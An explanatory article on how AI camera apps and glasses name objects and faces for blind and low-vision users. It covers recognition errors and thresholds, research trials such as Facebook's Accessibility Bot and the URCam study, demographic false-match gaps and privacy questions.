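# AI camera recognition for blind and low-vision people: naming faces and objects, its errors, and privacy

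## How cameras and AI name people and things for blind users

AI camera recognition software for blind and low-vision people takes a picture through a phone or camera glasses and says aloud what is in it. Depending on the product, it may read a label, name an object, describe a room or name the person in front of the user. About 43 million people worldwide are blind and another 295 million have a moderate to severe visual impairment, according to International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness figures cited in *Smart glasses find purpose among blind users* (Urbain, 2026). Only a small fraction of them use such software so far.

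### From a tin to a spoken answer

A blind cook wants chopped tomatoes but has two tins of the same size and nearly the same weight, one of tomatoes and one of sliced peaches. She opens Lookout, Google's Android app for blind and low-vision people, selects the food label mode and holds one tin in front of the camera. According to Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, the app needs either the barcode or the front of the label. She cannot tell which side is facing the lens, so she turns the tin slowly.

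Scanning the barcode is safer. On most European groceries it encodes thirteen digits, the last of which is a check digit. It is chosen so that if you add up all the digits, counting every second one three times, the total is a multiple of ten. If a scanner misreads a single digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten, and the scanner rejects the reading. Otherwise, the app looks the number up in a list of products. Failures usually happen because the barcode is out of the camera's view or the product is not on the list. Since its launch in 2017, Seeing AI, Microsoft's free app for blind users, has helped them find the barcode with beeps that speed up as it gets closer, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*.

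If only the front of the label is in view, the software has to identify the product by its appearance. Assigning a label to a thing in an image is called object recognition. (Object detection also gives the thing's position.) A typical recogniser is a neural network, a program whose internal numbers engineers have adjusted using many labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. It turns the pixels into a score for every product it covers. Suppose the tin scores 0.71 for chopped tomatoes, 0.22 for plum tomatoes of the same brand, and very little for everything else. The app announces the top-scoring label if its score is above a set threshold, and otherwise stays silent or reports that it has no answer. The synthetic voice that reads out the result doesn't convey the score, so "chopped tomatoes" sounds the same at 0.71 as it would at 0.99.

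All of this can happen on the phone. Lookout prompts the cook to download label data the first time she uses the food mode, which then works offline. Larger AI models mostly run in data centres, so an app that relies on one has to send the photo there and wait for the text. The privacy risk is smaller with a photo of a tin than with one of a bank statement. Blind Veterans UK's *So you're thinking of getting smart glasses?* advises caution with bank statements and medical letters because it is not always clear where a company processes the data, and recommends offline tools for anything confidential.

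### How much the user can see

"Blind" covers a wide range of sight. People with total blindness perceive no light, while those with light perception can tell a bright window from a wall but can't make out shapes. Low vision is useful sight that glasses, drugs or surgery cannot restore to normal. The World Health Organization counts people as blind when their better eye sees worse than 3/60, which means they must be closer than three metres to make out what someone with typical sight can see from sixty. Moderate and severe impairment fall between 3/60 and 6/18. Besides differing in acuity, people may have lost different parts of the visual field, such as the centre or the edges.

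How much a cook relies on the software depends on how much she can see. A cook with low vision may see a red blur where the label is, centre it in the picture, and afterwards hold the tin close enough to make out one large letter. A cook with only light perception can tell that the lamp is on. One with no light perception may photograph in the dark without knowing it. Google lists poor lighting, blur, low resolution and objects that block the view as things that spoil Lookout's image descriptions. Lookout can switch on the phone's flashlight automatically. Seeing AI has a separate function that turns brightness into a tone.

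Blind users also have to aim the camera. Aaron Preece, who is blind and edits the American Foundation for the Blind's magazine *AccessWorld*, told Urbain that with a phone "you have to hold the device in the right direction", and that a camera worn on the head is much more intuitive. A wider lens also helps. The start-up Agiga gave its EchoVision glasses a 110-degree camera angle, which its chief executive says takes in 50 percent more than other smart glasses do, so wearers need to turn their heads less. Software can also coach the user. *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) announced guided vision, a feature for Google's Gemini assistant that gives spoken directions to reframe the shot, pan across a space or centre an object.

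### Faces, and the four outcomes

Apps can identify products from barcodes or a general product list, but neither works for naming the user's friends. Face detection finds whether an image contains a face and where it is. Face identification compares that face with a stored set of known faces, called the gallery, and returns a name or "unknown". To make the comparison, software converts each face image into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. If the closest template in the gallery is similar enough to pass a set threshold, the app announces that person's name.

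James Fala, who teaches phone skills at Lighthouse Guild, an American organisation for people with vision loss, demonstrates Seeing AI. He points the phone at a colleague whose face he has saved by taking three photos, and the app says the man's name. When he points it at a colleague he has not saved, it says "One face, near center, five feet away". When he takes a still picture, the app adds guesses at age, hair colour and expression. A description such as a woman of about 21 with brown hair does not tell a blind user who she is.

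Whatever the target, an attempt at recognition can end in four ways.

| Outcome | The tin | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The app announces tomatoes, and the tin holds tomatoes | The app gives a friend's name, and it is that friend |
| Wrong answer | The app announces tomatoes, and the tin holds peaches | A false match: someone else gets the friend's name |
| Miss | The tin is in view and the app announces nothing | A person is in view and the app announces nobody |
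| Abstention | The app reports that it cannot identify the tin | The app reports a face but declines to name it |

These outcomes are harder to tell apart by ear than in a table. A right answer and a wrong one sound alike, and silence may mean that the shelf is empty, that the camera missed the tin, or that the score fell below the threshold. Lookout's text mode reduces this ambiguity slightly by alerting the user when it detects no text, so she knows to move the phone. With faces, "one face" and no name could mean a stranger, or a friend in bad light whose template fell just short of a match. The software can also give no answer because of company policy, even when it could produce one.

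If the maker raises the threshold, the app gives fewer wrong names but leaves more friends unnamed, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better picture or a better recogniser reduces both failures at once.

### From fixed labels to conversation

For most of their history, these apps chose answers from lists their makers had written, and part of Lookout still works that way. In its Find mode, the user picks one of seven categories, such as "Doors & Windows" or "Bottles & Cans", moves the phone around, and hears the direction and distance of any matching objects. This will lead a cook to her tins, but it won't tell her which one contains peaches.

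In 2023 Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up whose app had until then connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video, began testing an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, first called Virtual Volunteer and later Be My AI. GPT-4 is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question in ordinary language and answers in words. In OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, the start-up's technology chief, Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, contrasts it with basic recognition apps that "only tell you what's in front of you". His examples of what those apps can't tell a user are whether a packet of noodles has the right ingredients and whether an object on the floor is just a ball or something to trip over. The main novelty is that users can ask follow-up questions. A cook can ask what a tin contains, then how many grams, then whether the date on the lid has passed.

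Such a model converts the picture into a series of numerical codes, places them alongside the words of the question, and generates an answer one fragment of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. It needs no fixed list of products, so it can deal with a brand its makers never thought of. But it also has no single score for "peaches" that an app can easily compare with a threshold. Whether the model holds back from guessing therefore depends on whether it has learned to write that the label is out of view. A model that has not learned this well may give a plausible answer instead. A fluent statement about something that is absent from the image, or different there, is usually called a hallucination.

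Conversational answers can also be too long. A University of Maryland study found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers when they want one specific piece of visual information (reported in Mirchandani, 2026, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*). People listening to an answer can't skim it as a sighted reader would. Meta instead tuned the assistant in its glasses for brief replies, and in 2025 it added an optional setting for detailed ones, according to UploadVR.

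### The tools in late 2026

Seeing AI is still free, and Microsoft updated it in March 2026. According to the store description in AppFollow's *Seeing AI*, the app reads barcodes and printed text, identifies banknotes, describes photos and answers follow-up questions about them, finds personal objects the user has taught it, and recognises friends and coworkers from saved photos. Lookout does much of this, but none of its seven modes names people. Be My AI is part of the Be My Eyes app. Many blind people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which also accept pictures.

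ScribeMe, a newer app made by a blind Egyptian entrepreneur, runs on phones and on Meta's glasses. It has thousands of users across 140 countries, according to *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026). The entrepreneur's 16-year-old sister, who is also blind, used it on safari in Kenya for a running description of the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing.

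Envision, a Dutch company that launched camera glasses for blind people in 2020, will stop development on 31 December 2026 unless a partner takes over, its founders announced in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026). The app's online features will then wind down. A final free version will keep whatever features the company manages to move onto the phone, but it won't get updates or support. The founders had noticed that growth slows sharply at around a million users, even for products that are cheap or free, and others in the field told them the same. They write that for most blind people, poverty, unemployment and lack of basic access come first. Blind users whose routines depend on an online service are exposed to such shutdowns in a way that owners of offline devices are not.

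OrCam makes a camera that clips magnetically to the arm of a pair of spectacles. The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, was selling the 23-gram MyEye Smart for £3,240 in December 2026. It works without wi-fi or a phone but lacks face recognition, which comes only with the MyEye Pro, according to RNIB's *Orcam MyEye Smart*. The Pro cost £4,440 in October 2025, according to RNIB's *OrCam MyEye Pro*. OrCam's *Empowering Accessibility with AI* lists face recognition for the MyEye 2 Pro, while for the newer MyEye 3 Pro it mentions descriptions and an AI assistant.

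Ordinary consumer glasses are cheap by comparison. Urbain found that Ray-Ban Meta glasses started at $299 in January 2026, when Envision was charging $699 for a pair it had developed with the Hong Kong firm Solos. Meta announced in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) that it is giving 15,000 pairs to the charity Vision Ireland, enough for every blind and visually impaired adult the charity supports. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* lists describing surroundings, reading text, identifying objects and connecting the wearer to live help as functions, but not naming people.

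### Asking a person instead

For live help, a blind person taps a button in the Be My Eyes app and a sighted volunteer answers. The two talk while the volunteer watches through the camera. Be My Eyes (2026) reports having 10 million volunteers and more than 1 million blind and low-vision users, in over 150 countries. The app also connects callers to trained company staff. For example, customers of Tracfone, an American mobile provider, can call at any hour and show an employee the SIM card they are trying to install. Since March, people wearing Meta's glasses have also been able to call company service centres and groups of friends and family, according to a second announcement from Be My Eyes (2026).

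Aira, an American company, offers a professional version with trained interpreters. Either the user pays for the minutes, or a business or public body does. Steve Kelley, who reviewed the Ray-Ban Meta glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind in autumn 2025, found that he could use Aira and the Be My Eyes volunteer service hands-free through the glasses, but not Be My AI.

A volunteer would probably identify the two tins more slowly than an app but more dependably. The volunteer can ask the cook to turn a tin and can say when the print is too small to read, though people misread labels too. The larger drawback is that a stranger sees what the camera shows, which many users would accept for a tin but fewer would for a medical letter. Google says that it and Aira are recruiting blind testers for an AI "Visual Interpreter", so the distinction between human and AI help may change.

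### Why an error costs a blind user more

If an app mistakes a tin of peaches for tomatoes, a sighted shopper can see the error by looking at the tin, but a blind cook cannot. She can use non-visual checking, which means testing the answer by touch, smell, sound, context, a second photo or a second app. She might shake the tin, or remember that the peaches were on the left. Opening it settles the matter but leaves her with an open tin of peaches. If she accepts the answer without checking, the result is an unnoticed error, and for something like a medicine bottle, the first sign of it may be the harm itself.

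The confidence threshold for naming an object should depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Let *W* be the harm from a wrong answer, *A* the harm from abstaining, and *p* the true chance that the top label is right, and assume a right answer does no harm. Speaking then does (1 − *p*) × *W* harm on average, so the app should speak only when *p* is greater than 1 − *A*/*W*. If a mistake is twice as bad as no answer, the threshold is 0.5. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. For a sighted user, *W* is small because she catches most mistakes at a glance, and *A* is small because she can read the tin herself. Both are larger for the blind cook, and a maker cannot protect her just by having the app abstain more often, because each abstention leaves her unable to tell the two tins apart.

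How large *W* gets depends on the task, and the published warnings mostly concern movement. In a footnote to Kay's announcement, Google tells people not to use Guided vision to navigate or detect obstacles. Blind Veterans UK tells readers never to rely on smart glasses to cross a road, and to put the cane, the guide dog and their own awareness first. Envision's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, despite his commercial interest in the product, told Urbain that he does not recommend smart glasses as a primary navigation tool because even a small margin of error can have serious consequences with obstacles. Meta goes further in its terms, as UploadVR pointed out, and warns users not to rely on the assistant's answers at all.

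Preece told Urbain that he finds the description of a photo he has taken helpful even when it is a bit off, because he still knows roughly what is in the picture.

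## Recognising friends by face: Facebook's 2018 trial and today's products

Software needs labelled pictures of a person before it can name them. In 2018 Facebook already had such pictures of many people, because its users had spent years tagging one another in photos. A team from Cornell Tech and Facebook used them to build Accessibility Bot, a prototype that told blind people which of their friends were in front of the phone. Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe how they designed it, and what happened when six people used it for a week, in *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*. They say every earlier team had tested its system only under controlled conditions.

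### What eight people wanted to know

The team began with hour-long interviews with eight legally blind people aged 20 to 64. The team defined legal blindness as an acuity of 20/200 or worse in the better eye, even with correction, or a visual field no wider than 20 degrees. Participants described recent social occasions and the difficulties they had finding people there.

All eight could recognise friends by voice, but only once the friends spoke. Calling out "Who's here?" doesn't work in a library, and nobody hears it in a busy restaurant. Phoning a nearby friend helps, but not always. One woman had arranged to meet her husband, who is also blind, inside the front door of a shopping mall. They came in from different sides, and eventually a stranger told her that a blind man was standing about ten feet away.

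Everyone put names first. Six also wanted to know where people were relative to themselves, five wanted descriptions of appearance, and three wanted facial expressions. Those interested in appearance mostly still had a little sight or had lost it later in life. One woman didn't need a list of everybody in the room, since she would usually be looking for someone in particular. Others wanted information that face recognition doesn't provide, such as who had come with whom and who was free to talk.

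### How Accessibility Bot worked

The bot was a contact in Facebook's Messenger app and ran on Android phones with the built-in screen reader. A user opened a chat with it, turned on the camera and heard how many faces were in view. If there was at least one, she double-tapped the screen to send a single frame to a Facebook server. A few seconds later, the screen reader announced something like "two people, from left to right, may include", followed by the names. She could then swipe to a person for details such as glasses, a beard or a guessed mood. The server discarded the picture afterwards.

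To make the bot more accurate, the researchers limited the gallery to at most 200 people, the friends with whom the user had the closest ties on Facebook. The gallery left out any friend who had turned off tag suggestions, the setting that let Facebook recognise a person in other people's photos. The bot labelled anyone else in the frame an "unknown person".

Two design choices made the system less accurate. The researchers gave no spoken help with aiming beyond the number of faces, because such help is slow. In an earlier experiment with a guided camera, blind users took 35 seconds on average to photograph a portrait hanging on a wall, and a person at a party would have moved away by then. The researchers also required the double tap, so that the system would identify people nearby only when the user chose to. But the tap sometimes shook the phone and blurred the picture, especially for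 one participant who could use only her right hand. All six participants would have preferred continuous recognition.

### A week of use

Two of the six participants were totally blind, two had what the researchers call ultra low vision, and two had more sight. (Facebook's own summary, *Designing a face recognition application for people with visual impairments* (Reynolds and Wu, 2018), gives the number as seven, but the paper lists six.) After a one-hour lesson, they used the bot for seven days, answered eight questions each evening and came back for an interview. All of them tried it at home with family, five at small gatherings and three at work events. Some also pointed it at themselves. One man, whom the paper calls Peter, used it as a mirror and took "no facial hair" to mean he had shaved properly.

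Facebook's algorithm had scored above 97 percent on a standard test set of about 60,000 pictures from public Flickr albums, showing some 2,000 people. The participants thought the bot was right much less often, 63 percent of the time on average, with estimates ranging from 20 to 90 percent.

The first figure comes from counting correct answers, while the second averages six people's impressions, which they had often formed by asking a sighted companion whether the bot was right. The bot's true accuracy that week is unknown because the researchers chose not to collect photos of people outside the study. With only six estimates and a standard deviation of 0.25, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.37 to 0.89, which is wide but entirely below 0.97.

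Much of the gap comes from the photos. Flickr photos mostly show people in focus and in the frame, whereas the participants' pictures were often dark or blurred, or cut off part of the face. Matt, one of the two totally blind participants, found the bot decent with a full face, but "If it was dim, not accurate at all". Some friends no longer looked like their tagged photos. Susan tried the bot on a colleague who was walking away from her and hoped it would mention his crutch, but it couldn't. Peter's weak mobile connection also made the bot very slow, and he did not know that wi-fi would help.

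Participants with less sight found it harder to aim the camera. Those with some vision could hear "one face" and then use their sight to centre it. Even so, Kate, who sees light and shadows, had to walk right up to people at a big party and say "I'm sorry, can I take your photo?" The two totally blind participants knew roughly where people were but couldn't reliably get a whole, sharp face into the picture. They needed the bot most but found it the least useful, although one of them, Anne, began to call it a little helpful in her last two uses, so practice may help.

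Results from an earlier prototype, a smartwatch with a camera in its strap, also suggest that tests with blindfolded sighted people overstate how well a device works. Zhao and colleagues report that it was 83 percent accurate with five blindfolded sighted people and 63 percent with two people who had low vision.

Participants disagreed about how much a wrong name mattered. Anne stopped trusting the bot and said "I'd rather trust a human". Peter was content, saying "at least it gives me something to work with". Susan wanted the bot to tell her how sure it was, for example 60 percent.

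### Why a good recogniser still gives wrong names

When a user double-taps, software finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and passes it through a neural network that outputs a template. Training makes templates of the same person point in nearly the same direction, and templates of different people point in different directions. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two templates, *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

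Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and Maria has the best score in the gallery, 0.66, so the app says "Maria". If dim light had pulled her score down to 0.57, the app would have treated her as an unknown person. If a stranger who resembles Maria scores 0.61, the app also says "Maria".

A score of 0.66 does not mean a 66 percent chance that it is Maria. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, warns against reading scores as probabilities in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000, and a threshold set for one version of an algorithm may not work for the next. To tell Susan "60 percent sure", a maker would first have to measure how often matches with a given score are correct in photos that blind people take.

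The chance of misnaming a stranger depends as much on the size of the gallery as on the threshold. The false-match rate, *f*, is the chance that one comparison between two different people passes the threshold. A stranger avoids a wrong name only if her comparisons with all *n* people in the gallery fall below the threshold, so the chance of misnaming her is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Zhao and colleagues don't give a false-match rate for their bot, but at an illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000, with 200 friends enrolled, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

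Now imagine a party where the user points the phone at 100 strangers and five friends, and the app recognises friends 90 percent of the time. It will announce about 4.5 correct names and about two wrong ones. Roughly three in ten of the names she hears are therefore wrong, even though only one comparison in 10,000 goes wrong. Here is the same party with other settings:

| Friends in the gallery | False-match rate per comparison | Wrong names from 100 strangers | Share of announced names that are wrong |
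|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 80% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 31% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

The table keeps the 90 percent fixed so that the rows can be compared, but a stricter threshold would also leave more friends unnamed. This kind of error also depends on who is present. It cannot happen at a family dinner with no strangers, although the app may still mistake one relative for another.

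The formula relies on the comparisons being independent, meaning that a stranger's resemblance to one friend doesn't affect the chance of resembling another. But real galleries contain sisters and cousins, and a face that resembles one of them is more likely to resemble the others. NIST adds that some search algorithms adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery or don't compare the face with every entry, and the formula is wrong for those. With continuous recognition, which the participants wanted, every new frame gives a stranger another chance to be misnamed, but an app could wait until several frames give the same name.

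### What the best algorithms can do now

Face recognition has improved a great deal since the trial. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with photos of 12 million other people. When he searched with a full-profile photo of himself from 2014, current algorithms ranked the portrait first.

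The figures from NIST's formal tests are just as good. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people in the gallery, at a threshold where one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery produced a false match. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers NIST's test of one-to-one comparisons, which has more than 350 entries. The algorithm in 112th place on border-crossing photos failed to match 1.08 percent of pairs of photos of the same person, at a false-match rate of one in a million. That corresponds to the last row of the table. If the guests at the party stood still for a border camera, an unremarkable algorithm would name nearly all the friends and rarely misname a stranger.

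NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother says recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable angle, light, sharpness and resolution. One of his slides puts the limit as low as five degrees of turn to either side, although the profile search shows that the best algorithms can handle much larger angles.

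When a photo falls outside the conditions a face recognition system is designed for, false matches and misses can both become more common, so an app may name the wrong person instead of staying silent. Grother shows that this happens as a face turns away from the camera. Very small faces can also produce high similarity scores between different people. His example is an image of 32 by 24 pixels, and a face across a large room may not occupy much more than that. An app for blind users could guard against these errors by refusing to name a face that is too small or turned too far, and asking the user to move closer.

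Faces also change with age, most quickly in childhood. Peter had hoped the bot could find his child in public. Grother reports that in one test of a Clearview AI algorithm, searches failed for 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys when the stored photo dated from their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. A parent would need to replace the saved photos fairly often.

### Whose faces get mixed up

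False matches are more common for some groups than for others. NIST used one algorithm to compare photos of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, at a threshold meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

If a user has enrolled twenty friends from her church, all of them Nigerian women over 65, the formula above gives about a 24 percent chance that this algorithm would assign one of their names to a stranger from the same group. For a young Polish man with twenty Polish friends of his own age, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

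Better photos would not remove this difference, because such false matches occur even in pristine images. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains this and says that one cause is a shortage of people from the affected group in the training pictures. Misses, however, depend heavily on how the picture is taken. The miss rate rises when dark-skinned people are underexposed, when fair-skinned people are overexposed, or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. A blind user may have no way of noticing these problems.

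The size of the gap depends on the algorithm, and NIST finds that some developers have reduced it since 2019. It advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. In a phone app, that would protect the woman with the church friends from false matches, but the app would fail to name friends more often for everyone.

### Putting the camera on the body

A wearable camera ought to help if aiming is the main difficulty. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology strapped one with a 170-degree lens to the chests of 12 visually impaired people, who then sat at a table and talked with three to five sighted people. *A Multimodal Assistive System for Helping Visually Impaired in Social Interactions* (Sarfraz, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2017) reports a face recognition accuracy of 89 percent on recordings of these sessions. That is not far from the 90 percent assumed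 for the party, and unlike the estimates in the Facebook trial, it comes from checking the system's output. But everyone was seated, close by and indoors. Using the system also took effort, as the participants' average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 3.9 without it to 5.6 with spoken names, and to 7.3 when a vibrating belt also indicated directions.

People who are walking are harder to capture on camera. At the University of Maryland, ten blind people wearing camera glasses each walked eight times down a corridor 20 metres long and two metres wide. Each time, a different sighted person came the other way, and the blind participant had to ask them for the number of a nearby office. The glasses sent one picture a second to a server, which checked it for a face and reported where the person was, how far away, and whether they were looking at the wearer.

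Lee, Sato and colleagues examined 3,175 camera frames by hand for *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021). The passerby's head was in 98 percent of frames when the passerby was more than six feet away, but in only 56 percent within six feet, the distance at which people talk. Many wearers moved their heads from side to side as they walked, and more so in conversation. Some stood beside the passerby without facing them. Three who had been blind from birth and had never used a wearable camera did this most, and up to 91 percent of their conversation frames lacked the person or the head. Designers can't assume that blind wearers will keep the camera pointed at the person they are talking to, as sighted people do by looking at each other.

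The software detected a person in only 33 percent of the frames that showed one, and in only 34 percent of those with a visible head. In about 80 percent of these misses, the passerby was more than 16 feet away and the face was too small for the software to detect. When the passerby was closer, the camera often failed to capture the face.

The software never reported a person who wasn't there, but it had little opportunity to make that mistake, since somebody was always coming down the corridor and there were no posters of faces on the walls. Once it had detected someone, it correctly placed them on the left, on the right or in the middle 90 percent of the time, but judged distance correctly only 62 percent of the time. Delays also caused errors. One wearer heard that a person was in front of him after that person had walked away.

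The glasses could also name five members of the laboratory, from 144 labelled photos. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the names were right, but seven of the ten wearers felt confident about them, apparently because they could check a name against the person's voice. They had no such check for distance and gaze, and seven said they had no sure way to tell whether the system was wrong. This may be the best argument for naming people before other visual details, since a misnamed friend will usually correct the mistake by speaking if the user greets her.

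### Galleries that users build themselves

Today's assistive products have no social network to draw on, so users of Seeing AI and the OrCam models that recognise faces photograph and label people themselves. Envision's app has a similar feature, but its users may have to rebuild their face galleries elsewhere if the company winds down as planned. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018, they found no published usability study of either Seeing AI or OrCam.

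A gallery of this kind is small, which reduces errors. By the arithmetic above, going from 200 people to 20 cuts wrong names about tenfold at the same threshold. The gallery can also include people who aren't on Facebook, which Anne had missed when she met such friends. The photos may also suit the task better, because they are taken with the same camera, and often by the same unsteady hand, as the pictures the app will later have to match.

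On the other hand, the user has to do all the work, and the hardest part is taking good pictures of faces. She has to ask each person to pose, which is easy with a sister but awkward with a new colleague. She also has to notice when the pictures are out of date. Facebook's gallery grew automatically as friends posted and tagged photos, and it included people the user would never have thought to enrol. Kate pointed out that she had far more friends on Facebook than she could recognise by voice. A small gallery of family and close colleagues mostly contains people whose voices the user already knows, so it helps mainly when they are silent or the room is loud.

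One of the wearers in Maryland suggested a compromise. She had been to a convention of the American Council of the Blind, where rooms were full of blind people who didn't know who else was there. She thought they could all share their pictures with one another, which would give each of them a large gallery of people who had chosen to be in it, though someone would still have to organise this.

### What Facebook deleted in 2021

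In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the feature on. Meta acknowledged that the feature was useful to blind people, but said it had to weigh such uses against growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The company was also facing lawsuits over biometric data.

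The immediate loss for blind users was that photo descriptions in their news feeds could no longer use face recognition to name friends. Facebook had been generating these descriptions for people who use screen readers since before the trial, and by 2018 they were available in 29 languages, according to Reynolds and Wu. At the time of the announcement, they named people in about 4 percent of photos. Afterwards, they could still give the number of people in a photo.

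Accessibility Bot was only a research prototype, so the wider public lost nothing when it disappeared. But the deletion removed the large gallery of faces that had made it possible, which a blind person could use without photographing anyone. Friends can still tag each other by hand in Facebook photos, which helps a blind user know who is in the pictures in her feed, but not who is in the room with her.

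## Can blind users notice a wrong label? The URCam experiment

When an app misidentifies a friend, the friend will usually correct it by speaking, but a blind user has to catch a wrong label on groceries herself. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) tested how often people notice such mistakes. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people an imperfect object recogniser and asked them to judge every label it produced.

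### Fifteen groceries on a table

The participants were 32 to 70 years old. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four described themselves as legally blind. They took part at home, with an iPhone 8 and 15 products that the researchers had delivered. They wore camera glasses so that an experimenter could follow the test over Zoom.

The app, URCam, ran a neural network that the researchers had adjusted using 3,375 photos of the same 15 products, all taken by blind people in an earlier study. Its task was easier than that of Lookout or Seeing AI because it only had to choose among 15 labels and its training photos resembled the ones it would receive.

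URCam answered "Don't know" to a photo if the top product's score was below 0.4 or if the entropy of all 15 scores was above 2.0. Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread, from zero when one product has the whole score to a maximum when all 15 have equal shares. These rules stop the app from labelling a photo that doesn't clearly resemble any product, but they do little when a photo could be either of two products. Suppose a can scores 0.52 for Coca-Cola, 0.46 for Diet Coke and almost nothing for the rest. The top score is high enough and the entropy is only about 0.8 (1.2 if measured in bits), so the app announces Coca-Cola even though Diet Coke is almost as likely.

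After a "Don't know", participants took more photos until the app gave a label. Then they said whether the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all 15 products twice, in a new order the second time, for 30 trials each.

### Half the errors went unnoticed

The labels were right 76 percent of the time. On average, each participant's trials came out like this:

| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
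|---|---|---|
| Label was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Label was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

(The numbers add up to 29.5 rather than 30. The certainty ratings do too, so judgements are probably missing for six of the 360 trials.)

On average, participants caught 49 percent of the errors they encountered, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 69 percent. The rate varied widely between participants (standard deviation 32 percentage points). In seven trials, a participant couldn't tell whether the label was right. Hong and Kacorri counted these as rejections, which slightly inflates the catch rate if any of those labels were wrong.

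The 3.67 unnoticed errors make up about 12 percent of all the answers, but about 14 percent, or one in seven, of the 25.5 answers participants accepted. The second figure matters more because users act only on answers they accept. If participants had accepted every answer, 24 percent would have been wrong, so their checking helped. It also had little downside, since they rejected less than one correct label each on average.

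Participants' certainty was a poor indicator of whether the label they accepted was right. They were certain or very certain in 90 percent of the trials in which they accepted a right label, and in 84 percent of those in which they accepted a wrong one.

Practice didn't help either, which isn't very surprising, because people can't learn from mistakes they never find out about. Participants caught 51% of the errors the first time through the products and 46% the second time, not a significant difference. On the second pass they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, and felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes changed its answer for the same product.

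People might be better or worse at noticing errors in their own kitchens. The participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard the list of products beforehand, while someone making dinner is thinking about other things. But she also knows what she bought and where she put it. Newer recognisers make fewer errors than URCam's network, which was an old design, but that doesn't by itself mean that people notice a larger share of them.

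### Why touch fails on look-alikes

One participant easily caught a mix-up between diced tomatoes and chicken broth because the broth was more liquid. But 11 of the 15 products closely resembled another in the set: two colas, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water, two coffees, two dried herbs and three brands of salty snacks. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke have the same shape and texture and weigh nearly the same, so people can't tell them apart by touch. Hong and Kacorri think such pairs explain much of the low catch rate.

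This is a general problem with checking by touch, because products that differ only in their printing feel the same and are also the hardest for a camera to tell apart. A recogniser's errors therefore tend to stay within a family of similar products, where touch is of little use. If the errors were random, the recogniser would often make mistakes like calling a cola a bag of crisps, which the user would catch at once.

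One participant did catch a LaCroix error by comparing answers. The app had said "apricot" for both cans, but she knew that one of them was mango, so she could tell that one answer was wrong, though not which one.

### People who say they meet no errors

Before the test, the researchers interviewed the same 12 people about the camera apps they already used, which gave 20 combinations of a person and an app. In six of these, the person said the app never got anything wrong, and in nine, the person never checked it. One man said of Seeing AI, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." A woman who used the same app said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

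A user who says her app makes no errors may have a very accurate app, or she may not have noticed its errors. Someone who catches half the errors of an app that is right 76 percent of the time will believe it is right 88 percent of the time. Even after the test, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify. User reviews and satisfaction surveys therefore probably make these apps look more accurate than they are. Participants in Facebook's trial, who estimated the app's accuracy at only 63 percent, often had a sighted companion to ask.

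### How people check answers in daily life

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who regularly used such apps about non-visual checking. Most advised beginners to try an app first on things where a mistake does no harm. One interviewee tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell.

Many errors are easy to catch because they make no sense. One participant automatically corrects "dot corn" to "dot com", and another had never heard of "Heetos" and was pretty sure it meant Cheetos. Plausible errors are more dangerous. Seeing AI read one participant's paperwork deadline, printed as 10/01, as October 1st when it was actually January 10th.

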